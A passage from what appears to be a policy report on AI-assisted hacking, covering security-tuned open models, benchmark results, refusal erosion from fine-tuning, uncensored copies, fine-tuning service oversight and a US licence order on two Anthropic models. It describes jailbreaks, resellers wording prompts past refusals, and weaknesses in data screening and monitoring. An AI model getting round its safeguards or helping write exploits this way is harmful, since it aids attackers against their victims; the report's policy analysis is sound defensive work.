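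OpenAegis was trained on the same type of task it was tested on, with the same kind of automatic check, although no cases appeared in both. OpenAI's model was trained on easier puzzles, then tested on professional ones and on whole networks.

Other results suggest that gains shrink as tests differ more from the training. Li and colleagues' models gained between 8.7 and 41.5 points on CyberGym but only 6.7 to 13.0 points on capture-the-flag puzzles. None reached the top two levels of ExploitBench, which require a model to gain broad control over the program it attacks. The team then trained a fourth model specifically on exploits, which completed 19% of the benchmark's steps, up from 13%, but still never took full control. Lbath and colleagues' largest model gained 14.7 points on repairs in C and C++, the languages of its training examples, but only 2.6 points on repairs in three other languages.

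Some of this shrinkage may occur only because the more distant tests are harder. The similarity between training and test tasks still seems the best single explanation for the gap between the two studies, because it fits both results and the pattern elsewhere. This is an inference, because nobody has measured how much OpenAegis benefited from that similarity. There is firmer evidence that a stronger teacher helps, but it comes from repairing flaws, and OpenAI's own attempt suggests otherwise.

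An inspector should therefore not treat OpenAegis's 28.5 points as a measure of added danger. A better test would use flaws that developers fixed after the model's training ended, and would include working exploits.

### Tuning compared with a better base model

Tuning an older open model for hacking currently adds less capability than switching to a newer model. Li and colleagues' best tuned model solved 63.2% of CyberGym. They also ran three general-purpose open models under the same conditions. DeepSeek-V4 Flash solved 70.7%, GLM-5.3 solved 80.6% and Kimi K3 solved 82.9%. Kimi K3's score is close to the 85.6% that OpenAI reports for the closed GPT-5.5-Cyber.

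An attacker could tune one of the stronger models. None of these teams did, so the gain is unknown. The pattern in Li and colleagues' results suggests that the gain would be fairly small on CyberGym, where there is little room for improvement. It could be larger on exploit writing.

On these figures, a definition of security-tuned models based on improvement over the base model would cover OpenAegis and all three of Li and colleagues' main models but exempt Kimi K3. A fixed limit of 70% on CyberGym, under Li and colleagues' conditions, would cover the three general-purpose models and none of the tuned ones. The fixed limit would better serve governments mainly concerned with the most capable open models.

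A rule on tuning would still have some effect, because tuning makes small models much more useful. After tuning, Li and colleagues' 35-billion-parameter model solved half of the cases, up from one in ten. A model of that size needs far less hardware than Kimi K3, so an attacker could run many copies, or run it on private machines where no cloud company could notice.

A separately trained planner can also make an unmodified model better at hacking. Du and colleagues tuned a small Qwen model to write short plans covering, for example, which part of a program to inspect and what kind of input to try. A second, unmodified model carried out the plans. With this planner, and up to eight attempts per case, the success rate of the open-weight GLM 5.1 rose from 58.5% to 71.0%.

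The same planner also worked with the closed model GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 solved 23.5% of the cases in a single attempt of at most 15 minutes, 77.0% when it could try repeatedly and learn from its failures, and 84.5% when it also had the tuned planner. Most of the improvement came from the extra attempts, which require no training.

A rule on security-tuned models would cover the planner, which never runs a command, but not the model that does. It would have even less effect on systems like the one in *DoGNAVY-Exploit* (2026), where software divides an attack into stages, runs several open-weight agents in parallel and gives them expert knowledge and a shared memory. The study reports that this brings open-weight models close to the leading closed ones at exploiting flaws, for much less money. An agreement that restricts only training would not cover this way of adding skill.

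### When tuning weakens refusals by accident

Tuning for skill can also change how readily a model helps with harmful requests. *CyberLLMInstruct* (ElZemity, Arief and Li, 2025) collected 54,928 instructions with answers on subjects such as malware, phishing and password attacks, and used them to tune seven open models. Each took less than two days to tune on a cluster with an A100, a common data-centre GPU. The models learned a good deal about security. Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, improved from 71% to 88.5% on a test of 10,000 questions.

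The models became much easier to manipulate. One test used prompt injection, which means wording an input so that the model abandons its instructions or rules. Llama 3.1 8B's score fell from 0.95 to 0.15, where 1 is fully secure and 0 is completely vulnerable. All seven models got worse in all ten categories of the test.

This score measures how well a model holds up against disguised or manipulative prompts, so a model could do badly on it while still refusing most plain requests for malware. ElZemity and colleagues mixed malicious instructions with ordinary security material in the training data to study the risk. Their result shows what can happen when researchers with a defensive purpose train on realistic attack material, but it is weaker evidence about training on purely defensive data.

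Other work suggests that the problem is wider. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which some choices of harmless training examples weakened a model's safety. Li and colleagues tested their three tuned models and the originals on harmful security requests, both in single messages and in longer conversations. The tuned models complied more often in five of the six comparisons. In the longer conversations, where the tester could adapt to the model's answers, they complied between 86.8% and 96.4% of the time. The team had trained them for helpfulness and skill, with no separate safety training.

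Developers can limit this damage. ElZemity, Arief and Li (2025), in *Analysing Safety Risks in LLMs Fine-Tuned with Pseudo-Malicious Cyber Security Data*, repeated their experiment with a different testing tool. After tuning, Mistral 7B failed 68.7% of the prompt-injection tests, up from 9.1%. They reworded the training data to include warnings about misuse, legal limits and defensive uses. A model tuned on the new version failed only 6.3%. Their results cover safety and running time, so it is less clear whether the reworded data teaches security equally well.

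Developers can also repair a model after tuning. *Cybersecurity AI (CAI) Dataset* (2026) recommends a further round of safety training to recover the refusals that security tuning erodes. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) proposes copying the part of the base model's weights associated with refusing into the tuned model.

This makes intent a poor basis for a rule. If an agreement prohibited training "for the purpose of removing safeguards", a company that tuned a model to find bugs and weakened its refusals without noticing would not have violated it. An attacker could train on the same data and claim the same purpose. To disprove this claim, a government would need internal messages or testimony, which it would rarely get from another country.

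A rule based on effects would be easier to apply than one based on intent. It could require developers to test a model's refusals before and after tuning, and to repair any large drop before release. This seems reasonable because the available repairs appear to need few resources. The rule would also cover careless developers, who may outnumber malicious ones. Intent could still affect the penalty.

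For open-weight models, such a rule would bind only the developer who publishes the tuned version. Anyone who downloaded it could remove the repaired refusals, and *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* notes that editing the weights can do this reliably. The rule would also cover companies that deliberately lower refusals for legitimate customers, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6-Cyber, so they would need a licence to do this.

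## Kimi K3 and the uncensored copies of open models

Kimi K3, which solved more of CyberGym than any other model Li and colleagues ran, comes from Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing. Moonshot began offering it through its own service on 16 July 2026 and published the weights later that month. The company also released a technical report and software for running AI agents at scale, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*. K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, about seven times as many as the base model of OpenAegis. At one byte per weight, it would need 2.8 terabytes of memory to hold them, far more than a home computer has, but a company can rent enough machines to run it.

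Moonshot's licence lets people use, modify and pass on Kimi K3. TechInformed reports that some businesses selling access to the model need a separate agreement with the company, and that products above a certain size must display Moonshot's branding. Neither condition applies to people who keep the model and its output to themselves, so the licence does little to control private modified copies.

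### The British and American tests

AISI tested K3 with its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and published the results a few days before the weights were due. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) tested the model on The Last Ones, the simulated company network with a 32-step attack, and on ExploitBench, which has 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine.

| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US closed models |
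|---|---|---|---|
| Average step reached in The Last Ones | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Flaws exploited to run any code the attacker chooses | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |

K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven. The institutes conclude that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if someone directs it and gives it a way into the network. TechInformed notes that the later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge, so K3's average of 17 steps probably represents less than half of the work.

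K3 is much better at triggering flaws than at turning them into working exploits. It came close to the best closed models on CyberGym but never gained full control in ExploitBench. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests this may be because Moonshot trained K3 on the answers of an Anthropic model, as an American accusation claims. Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests, so those answers would have contained little exploit work. This explanation is speculative, and Moonshot's next model was much better at exploits anyway.

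Irregular, the lab that also tested OpenAI's models, ran K3 itself rather than through Moonshot's service. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that K3 is the first open-weight model with a verified success on CyScenarioBench, the set of long attack scenarios. The first publicly evaluated models to solve any of these scenarios were closed models, in early 2026. On a harder set of tasks that require new research on real targets, K3 made progress but had no verified success.

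Open models seem to be catching up with closed ones in hacking skill. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, quotes AISI's first public analysis of the gap, which found that it had shrunk this year. The Decoder gives AISI's estimate as four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025. If that lag holds, an agreement that restricted only closed models would delay public access to a given level of skill by about half a year.

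### What K3 did not refuse

The most important result for a rule on derivatives is that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to write exploits or attack the simulated network. UK AISI and CAISI tested the American models with their outer safeguards switched off, but the public gets those models with the safeguards on. The table therefore understates how useful K3 is to an ordinary attacker compared with a closed model. The institutes do not report how often K3 declines plainly criminal requests, so its safeguards may still have some effect.

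Removing refusals adds little to a model that already attempts the work. A ban on models that refuse less than their base model would allow K3 but forbid an altered copy that was hardly more dangerous.

Such a ban would have more effect on open models with effective refusals. A developer who had put effort into safeguards would therefore see many more derivatives of its model banned than a developer who had neglected them. An agreement could avoid this by also requiring a minimum level of refusals in the base model.

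### Who makes and sells modified copies

Uncensored models are copies of open models modified to refuse fewer requests. They usually appear soon after a developer publishes a capable open model, sometimes within days. Many have had no extra training in hacking, and their users include writers and researchers who are tired of models refusing harmless requests.

The original developers can do little to stop this. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (De Gregorio, 2025) argues that it is technically infeasible to require them to prevent modification, because people run the models on their own machines.

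Some suppliers work openly. WhiteRabbitNeo, for example, is a series of published models tuned for both offensive and defensive security work. Its makers, whom a government can identify, present it as a tool for security professionals. A licensing authority could ask the makers to test a new version, add refusals or restrict who receives it, at least before they publish it.

Criminal products are harder to assess because their sellers have good reason to exaggerate and few customers can check which model they are using. De Gregorio mentions Xanthorox, which appeared on darknet forums in early 2025. Press coverage describes it as a system built for offensive operations that can run on private infrastructure.

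The seller of a product advertised as a custom hacking model may have tuned an open model or put a new interface on somebody else's uncensored copy. The seller may also be passing requests to a closed model through a stolen or misused account, with wording that gets past its refusals. In that case there is no modified model to ban, and the closed model's operator could stop the business by finding and closing the account. An agreement aimed at criminal sellers would work better if it covered the service they offer, whatever model it uses.

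### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot tried to reduce the hacking skill of its next open model, K3.1 Pro, before releasing it. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model, announced in October, as K3 with much more reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task. Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) reports that the model's ability to find and exploit flaws rose steadily as Moonshot increased this training. The company traced the rise to security material in its general training data and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning.

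Moonshot removed security-related data from both places and kept the general coding tasks. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the company does not want its open weights to push hacking ability beyond what already exists. Moonshot says K3.1 Pro is still behind closed models that have been public for at least three months.

To measure the effect of the cuts, Moonshot compared the released model with a version trained without them. Its internal test uses recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel and Node.js, a program for running JavaScript on servers, with the usual defences on. The model receives the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and has three attempts to make the software run code of the model's choosing. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the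 scores.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |

Without the cuts, the new training would have raised K3's score by 57.2 percentage points. The cuts removed 9.5 of those points, or about a sixth. The released model fails twice as often as the unfiltered one, which would matter to an attacker who needed to exploit one particular flaw, but much less to one who could choose among many.

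Some of the remaining skill may come from general coding practice, since a model that can read a large program and correct its own mistakes has much of what exploit writing requires. Some may also come from security material that the filter missed. Moonshot's comparison does not show how much each contributed. If general coding practice accounts for most of the remaining skill, a better filter would not help much, and Moonshot could reduce the skill further only by making the model worse at the coding work its customers pay for.

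The scores come from Moonshot's own test, which outsiders cannot repeat, and they cannot be carried over to other tests. K3 solved a third of Moonshot's tasks but none of the 41 in ExploitBench, although both tests require the model to run code of its choosing. The hint may make Moonshot's tasks easier, and ExploitBench's target, Chrome's JavaScript engine, may be unusually hard. The comparison between the two versions of K3.1 Pro is more reliable than either score alone because both versions were given the same test.

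K3.1 Pro also shows a problem with defining security-tuned models by their improvement over the original model. It is a further-trained version of K3 that solves almost two and a half times as many exploit tasks, so it would count as security-tuned even though Moonshot removed security data from its training. A developer could avoid the rule by calling a further-trained version a new base model, unless the agreement also defined when a model is new.

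### Whether tuning could restore the lost skill

Moonshot promised to publish K3.1 Pro's weights by 4 November, which would let anyone with enough hardware tune the model. A direct test would be to train the released model on security tasks and measure how much of the 9.5 points it regains. Moonshot is best placed to run this test because it has the benchmark and trained the unfiltered version. Until someone publishes such results, the best evidence comes from much smaller models and from subjects other than hacking.

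The evidence on filtering training data is fairly encouraging. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes 6.9-billion-parameter models whose developers removed texts related to biological weapons from the data before initial training. The models withstood 10,000 steps of further training, on about 300 million tokens, meant to teach them the missing knowledge. They held out more than ten times as long as models protected by the best post-training methods. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) likewise find that fine-tuning quickly undoes attempts to make a finished model forget something, while the effects of filtering the initial training data last longer.

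Glarou and Jaggi also went beyond filtering by repeatedly adjusting a model's weights during initial training to make it worse at predicting medical texts. An attacker then needed more than 20 times as much medical text to bring a billion-parameter model up to the level of an unfiltered one as they needed after filtering alone. Nobody knows whether this would work for exploit writing, or for a model thousands of times larger.

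Filtering probably protects K3.1 Pro less than it protected the models in the two studies, partly because Moonshot filtered only after K3's initial training. K3.1 Pro therefore kept whatever K3 had already learned about security. In the two studies, filtering began at the start of training.

The second reason is that training data for hacking is easier to get. *Deep Ignorance* acknowledges that 10,000 training steps is not much, since an attacker who can run a hundred can run thousands more at little extra cost. It suggests that attackers may struggle to find good data, and notes that the wider collection of texts and tests from which its biology material came cost over $200,000 to make. For hacking, public collections already contain thousands of repaired flaws, like those Yang and colleagues used to train OpenAegis.

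An attacker can also supply missing knowledge without training the model. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* could still use dangerous information when it was in the prompt. Irregular found that K3 was particularly good at adapting public exploit techniques to new conditions. K3.1 Pro, a more capable model, could probably do the same with a published description of a similar flaw.

However, tuning a model this large takes a lot of hardware. Yang and colleagues used 256 GPUs for a model one-seventh the size. The gains from tuning also vary greatly, and OpenAI gained almost nothing with gpt-oss. Moonshot's comparison shows that security data improves this model when included in a very large training run, but a smaller round of tuning afterwards might recover less.

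A well-funded company or a state could probably close much of the gap between the two versions of K3.1 Pro by tuning the weaker one. Most attackers would have little reason to try, because DeepSeek V4.1-Flash already scores halfway between the two on Moonshot's test, and switching to it costs far less than tuning. Filtering by one company therefore does little to limit what attackers can get unless its competitors do the same, which is an argument for a common rule.

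Such a rule could require developers to measure, before they publish a model, what capabilities an attacker could add to it. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* identifies careful selection of training data and audits with full access to the model as especially important for open-weight models. If the audit took place before release, testers could tune the model themselves and report the result while the developer could still withhold the weights.

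### What attackers have been using

In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents. According to CyberScoop, the attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models. The Centre judged that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not of a new kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

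This suggests that most of these attackers did not need security-tuned models. Security tuning should help most with difficult work such as writing an exploit for a well-defended program. An attacker who tries known techniques on thousands of badly maintained systems benefits more from a cheap model that keeps going. K3's results on the simulated network support this, because it sometimes completed a whole attack on a weakly defended company even though it was poor at advanced exploits.

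Some of the attackers may still have used uncensored copies, but this would be hard to establish afterwards. De Gregorio notes that investigators struggle to trace an attack to a particular open-weight model. The victim sees network traffic and perhaps some malicious code, and the record of which model produced them stays on the attacker's computer. Governments would find it equally hard to measure whether a ban on derivatives had reduced attacks.

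### What a ban on derivatives could reach

A ban would most affect people and companies that operate publicly. Sites that host models could remove versions advertised as uncensored or built for hacking, and could refuse new ones. Most users look for models on a few large sites, so this would make modified copies harder to find and might discourage casual misuse. Publishers could respond by dropping the labels. The sites would then have to test the models, and testing whether a model refuses requests takes much less work than testing how well it can hack.

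Governments could also impose conditions on publishers who use their own names. De Gregorio points out that the EU's AI Act applies when someone makes a model available in the EU, for instance by putting it on a hosting site, even if the publisher is elsewhere. An agreement could use the same principle to give governments a legal claim against a foreign publisher, though they would still need help from the publisher's country to enforce it.

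Regulation may be most useful if it targets companies that run modified models for customers. Few individuals can run a model as large as K3 themselves, so many would have to rent access from a company that has payment records and machines in a particular country. For the largest models, a rule on these companies would cover some users whom a rule on downloads would not. It would not work for small models that run on a single private machine.

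Criminal sellers already break the law and would ignore a ban, but a ban would still help the police if it made selling a hacking service an offence before any customer had attacked someone. To convict a seller of supplying a banned derivative, however, prosecutors would have to show which model the service used, and they might need to seize the service's computers to do so.

A ban largely cannot be enforced against private copies. It cannot delete files that people have already downloaded, and someone who modifies K3 on their own machines does not have to tell a publisher, a host or a customer. Police might find such a copy while investigating an attack and add a charge. States that tune open models for their own hackers have even less reason to expect to be discovered.

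A ban would also hinder some defenders. Moonshot argues that open models let more organisations inspect their own software, including old systems that rarely get a security review. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face used open-weight models to defend itself against OpenAI's agents in July. A ban limited to derivatives would leave defenders the base models, but some would lose versions that decline fewer legitimate requests. Licensing identified security teams to use those versions could reduce this loss.

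China may take a broader approach. AsiaOne reports that in October it proposed banning exports of technology that uses AI to generate or mutate malware, and restricting exports of AI tools for finding flaws. The draft rules were still open for public comment when Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro. They could cover K3.1 Pro if officials apply them to general-purpose models and treat publishing weights as an export. If officials apply them only to specialised tools, Chinese companies could keep publishing models that solve four-fifths of Moonshot's exploit tasks.

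## Fine-tuning services and what their operators can see

Most attackers don't own enough hardware to tune a model as large as Kimi K3.1 Pro, but they can pay a fine-tuning service to do it. One such service is Tinker, run by the American company Thinking Machines. The company's *Models & Pricing* lists training for Kimi K3.1 Pro at $32 per million tokens. At that price, 300 million tokens of further training, about the amount the *Deep Ignorance* models withstood, would cost about $9,600.

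Tinker also offers gpt-oss-120b, which is the base model of OpenAegis, and two of the three Qwen models that Li and colleagues tuned for their main tests. Tinker trains an adapter, a fairly small set of extra weights that changes how the base model behaves. Training an adapter may teach a model less than retraining all its weights. The customer also still has to find good training examples.

Governments can regulate the companies that operate fine-tuning services. The operator receives the data and produces the tuned model, so it could notice a security-tuned model before anyone uses it.

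### Who offers tuning in late 2026

| Operator | Closed models | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano, for existing customers only | – |
| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash and some older Gemini models | Llama 3.1 and others |
| Amazon | Its own Nova models and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku | gpt-oss-120b and several Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models |
| Thinking Machines | – | Kimi K3.1 Pro, GLM-5.3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, its own Inkling and others |

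OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service. It stopped accepting new tuning customers on 7 May 2026, and existing customers cannot start new jobs from 6 January 2027. A tuned model stops working when OpenAI retires its base model. OpenAI will retire GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini on 14 January 2027. It does not say whether safety was a reason for closing the service.

Google Cloud made tuning with worked examples generally available for Gemini 3.8 Flash on 20 November, according to its *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*. In September, it began previewing reinforcement learning for Gemini models. It lists no tuning option for the Gemini 4 models it released in November.

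The closed models that Amazon offers for fine-tuning are older. AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* lists a version of Claude 3 Haiku from March 2024. Amazon has also been adding open models. AWS's *Amazon SageMaker AI now supports serverless reinforcement fine-tuning for 12 additional models* (2026) announced the addition of several, including gpt-oss-120b, in March 2026.

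Customers can therefore tune some of the best open-weight models but not the best closed ones. Kimi K3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, both available on Tinker, each solved more than four-fifths of Moonshot's exploit tasks. For now, a rule on tuning services would matter most for those that offer open-weight models.

### What the terms say about hacking

Thinking Machines' *Service Terms of Use* limit Tinker to lawful purposes and forbid customers from sending malicious code through it. The company may also prohibit any use it considers harmful. The terms do not mention penetration testing.

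Thinking Machines is stricter about its own models. Its *Model Acceptable Use Policy*, dated July 2026, forbids using them to create cyberweapons or malicious code, or disabling their safeguards for prohibited purposes. The policy has no exception for authorised security testing, although testers write code that would be malicious if used without permission. A cautious testing firm might instead choose a Qwen model, which comes under its own developer's licence.

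Google offers cyber versions of several Gemini 4 models, but only to approved customers and only for defensive work. OpenAI also vets customers for its GPT-Cyber models. Amazon's tuning guide has no conditions specific to security work.

### From account to revocation

A customer who wants to tune a closed model on exploit examples first opens an account, which gives the operator a name, an email address and payment details. On Tinker, customers must also confirm that they are not under sanctions, but a criminal can lie about this. Maginative's *OpenAI Brings Reinforcement Fine-Tuning and GPT-4.1 Nano Fine-Tuning in the API* reported that only verified organisations could use OpenAI's reinforcement fine-tuning at launch, while any paying customer could tune GPT-4.1 nano on examples. A government could require operators to check identity documents and company registers, and to refuse customers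 they cannot identify.

The customer then uploads a file of sample requests with the desired answers. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* sets a minimum of 10 examples and reports improvements with 50 to 100. A person could read a file of that size, but security datasets can be far larger. ElZemity and colleagues' dataset had 54,928 entries, so an operator would have to rely mostly on software to screen it.

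The law could require the operator to keep the file a customer submits, or at least a hash of it, which is a short code that changes if the file changes. Investigators could later use the hash to check whether a file they had found was the same one. Thinking Machines already reserves the right to copy customer data as needed to comply with the law, so a legal duty to keep records should fit its terms.

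Microsoft runs its own tuning service for OpenAI's models and automatically screens the data customers upload. If the software finds content above a set level of harm, the job fails and the customer receives a message identifying the type of harm. Microsoft's sample message lists hate, self-harm and violence. An operator could add a filter for exploit code and send suspicious files to a specialist, who could ask what the customer intends to do.

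Research has shown that screening of training data is imperfect. Screening also produces false alarms. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a thread on OpenAI's customer forum, a customer complains that OpenAI rejected harmless data as unsafe without explaining what was wrong. Such complaints do not show how often this happens, but a customer cannot correct a file without knowing what triggered the refusal.

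Operators say they compensate for the weaknesses of screening by also testing the tuned model and monitoring its use. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) lists both among the existing defences. If a harmful file gets past screening, the tuned model may still fail the test, or the customer's later requests may look suspicious.

During training, the operator can record the base model, the data file, the method and the amount of computing used. Reinforcement learning can reveal more because it requires a program that selects which attempts to reward. Google lets customers supply this program as Python code. If the program rewards the model for crashing other software or retrieving a secret from a server, the operator has strong evidence that the customer is training it to hack. On Tinker, the customer's software directs the training and can calculate the rewards on the customer's machine,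 so Thinking Machines might never see that program.

OpenAI tests every tuned model in 13 safety categories before the customer can deploy it. If too many answers in a category fail, OpenAI blocks the model. None of the categories is specific to hacking, and the closest one covers instructions for illegal acts in general, with shoplifting as the example. A model could therefore probably pass these tests after learning to write much better exploits. Google's evaluation after tuning is optional, and the customer chooses what to measure, according to Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning*.

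A tuning service would be a good place to apply a rule requiring developers to test what a model refuses before and after tuning, because the operator has both versions and can run the same requests through each. The operator could also run a few exploit tasks, although a full benchmark with long attempts might cost more than the tuning itself.

A customer who tunes a closed model still has to send requests to the operator, so the operator can continue monitoring after tuning. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, OpenAI warns an organisation that repeatedly sends GPT-5 high-risk requests and cuts off its access if it continues, usually after seven days. OpenAI can also block individual users, but its current grounds for doing so cover biology and chemistry and don't mention hacking. Seven days would be too long for a rule on hacking, since an attacker may need the model for only a few hours.

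Monitoring is harder when the customer resells access, because the operator may know only the reseller. In November Google began letting resellers label each user's requests with an anonymous code, so that Google can trace violations to one user without suspending all of the reseller's users. OpenAI recommends similar codes but does not require them. A licence could require resellers to use these codes and to record the name behind each one. Without such a requirement, a criminal could avoid the operator's identity check by buying access from a careless reseller.

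An operator that discovers misuse can disable the tuned model or close the account, and the customer has no copy to keep using.

### When the customer downloads the result

On Tinker, the customer can download the tuned weights and run them elsewhere. Thinking Machines' *Manage Checkpoints* explains how to export either the adapter or a complete merged model. The customer can also send an adapter straight to Hugging Face with *tinker checkpoint*, the company's set of commands for handling saved models. The copy is private by default, but the customer can make it public.

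Before the download, Thinking Machines receives the training data and records each saved model's training run, type, size and date. It may review customer content by hand or with software, but under its terms it has no obligation to do so. The export instructions do not mention a safety test.

Any test would have to happen before the customer receives the weights, because the operator can't monitor use or revoke access afterwards. A government could require the operator to test security-tuned models and check the customer before releasing the weights. This would delay honest customers, who often save and compare several versions during a project. The operator could let them try the unfinished versions on its own service in the meantime.

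A refused customer can also go elsewhere, because the base models are public. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported that even Inkling was available on Hugging Face as well as Tinker. Tuning a downloaded copy would require suitable computers and enough skill to run the training. These requirements would stop some amateurs but might delay a competent group by only a few days.

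### Renting bare computers

A customer who rents computers from a cloud company can download an open-weight model, install training software and fine-tune the model there. The company need not receive the training data as a separate file, test the result or know that the customer is training a model. It may be technically able to inspect an ordinary rented machine, but customers would object to routine inspection because they also use these machines for medical records and trade secrets.

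Some providers deliberately make inspection much harder. Tinfoil sells access to sealed computing environments, with hardware protections designed to keep even Tinfoil from reading the work inside. According to its *Terms of Service*, Tinfoil can still see account and billing information, usage figures, security logs and some details of what the customer has deployed. It also acknowledges that hardware flaws and customers' mistakes can weaken the protection.

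A government could require computing providers to identify their customers and report unusually large rentals. This might reveal an attempt to tune Kimi K3.1 Pro, but it would also produce many reports about ordinary AI companies and miss small jobs. Yang and colleagues used 256 GPUs for OpenAegis, while Lbath and colleagues needed only one GPU for each training run.

Identity records would still help police who had traced an attack to a rented machine, but they would be much less useful for preventing the tuning, because the provider would not know which of its thousands of customers had loaded exploit data. A rule requiring providers to refuse security tuning would therefore be almost impossible to follow unless providers inspected every customer's work.

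### A testing firm and a criminal group

Suppose a penetration-testing firm and a criminal group each submit 2,000 examples of exploits for patched flaws, most of them taken from the same public collections. The firm wants to test its clients' networks, and the group wants to break into companies and demand ransoms.

| Fact | Testing firm | Criminal group | Would the operator know it? |
|---|---|---|---|
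| Training data | 2,000 exploit examples | Nearly the same examples | Yes, if it trains the model |
| Identity | Registered company with known staff | Front company | Only after checking more than payment details |
| Permission to attack | Contracts with clients | None | Only if it asks for proof |
| Actual targets | Clients' systems | Victims' systems | Possibly, if it runs the tuned model |
| Use of the results | Report to the client | Theft and ransom | Rarely |

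The operator knows more about a customer's training data than about anything else, but that data does little to distinguish the firm from the group. A filter strict enough to stop the group would also stop the firm. Testing the tuned models would not help either, because both would have learned nearly the same skills.

Checking the customer's identity is more useful. An established firm can show years of financial records, named employees and references from clients. A front company would struggle to fake all of these, though the group behind it might buy a real firm or steal a real firm's customer account. The check would also disadvantage honest newcomers, because a freelance researcher with no clients yet may look more suspicious than a carefully prepared front company.

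The firm's work is legal because the targets' owners permit it, but much of that permission does not exist when the model is tuned, because the firm will also use the model for clients it has not met. Its existing contracts may be confidential, and an operator that demanded copies would learn which companies were about to test their defences. The operator could instead ask the firm to promise to get permission before each test, but the group would make the same promise.

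If the tuned model stays with the operator, the firm could register each target before a test. The target's owner could confirm permission by placing a code on its server, as website owners already do to prove they control a domain. The operator could then stop the model from attacking any other address. This would catch the group if it ran its attacks through the service, but the group could instead ask for exploits and use them from its own computers. The operator would see a request for code and might never learn the target.

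With a downloadable model, the operator has to decide whether to release the weights before it knows any targets. It could give them to the firm, whose identity it had checked, and refuse the group. If the firm's model later leaked and police found the adapter on a suspect's computer, they could compare its hash with the operator's records and learn who had ordered it. Tinker lets customers permanently delete saved models, so the operator would have to keep the hash separately.

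If both customers rented bare computers, the provider could compare little except their identities and payments. The group would probably choose this option if tuning services checked customers strictly and computing providers did not. Identity checks would be harder to avoid if both kinds of business applied the same one, at least for models too large to train on privately owned hardware.

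## The US licence requirement for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department required a licence before any foreign national could use either of Anthropic's two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had no quick way to check users' nationality, and it responded by switching both models off for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the licence requirement as the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model (one of the most advanced available).

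### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released both models on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5 was open to the public, while Mythos 5 went to a small group of companies in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's trusted access scheme for defenders of important software. At 5:21 pm that Friday, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report, says that Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before giving access to foreign nationals anywhere in the world, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. The requirement applied to everyone who was neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, including some of Anthropic's own employees.

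The licence requirement took effect immediately, and Anthropic announced the same day that it was disabling both models for all customers (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, 2026). More time might not have solved the problem. Greenberg Traurig points out that people also reach a model through other companies' products and automated tools, so those companies might have to check their own users' nationality.

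Two weeks later Lutnick allowed a partial return of Mythos 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes his letter of 26 June, which came with a list of approved organisations. Those organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff could use Mythos 5 without a licence. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) describes the approved organisations as major US firms and government agencies. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) announced that Fable 5 would return the next day.

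| From | Customers with access to Fable 5 | Customers with access to Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The public | Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | None | None |
| 26 June | None | Listed US organisations |
| 1 July | The public | Listed US organisations, with others under discussion |

### What set off the order

The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. They had found a jailbreak, a way to get past a model's safeguards. When they used it, Fable 5 identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

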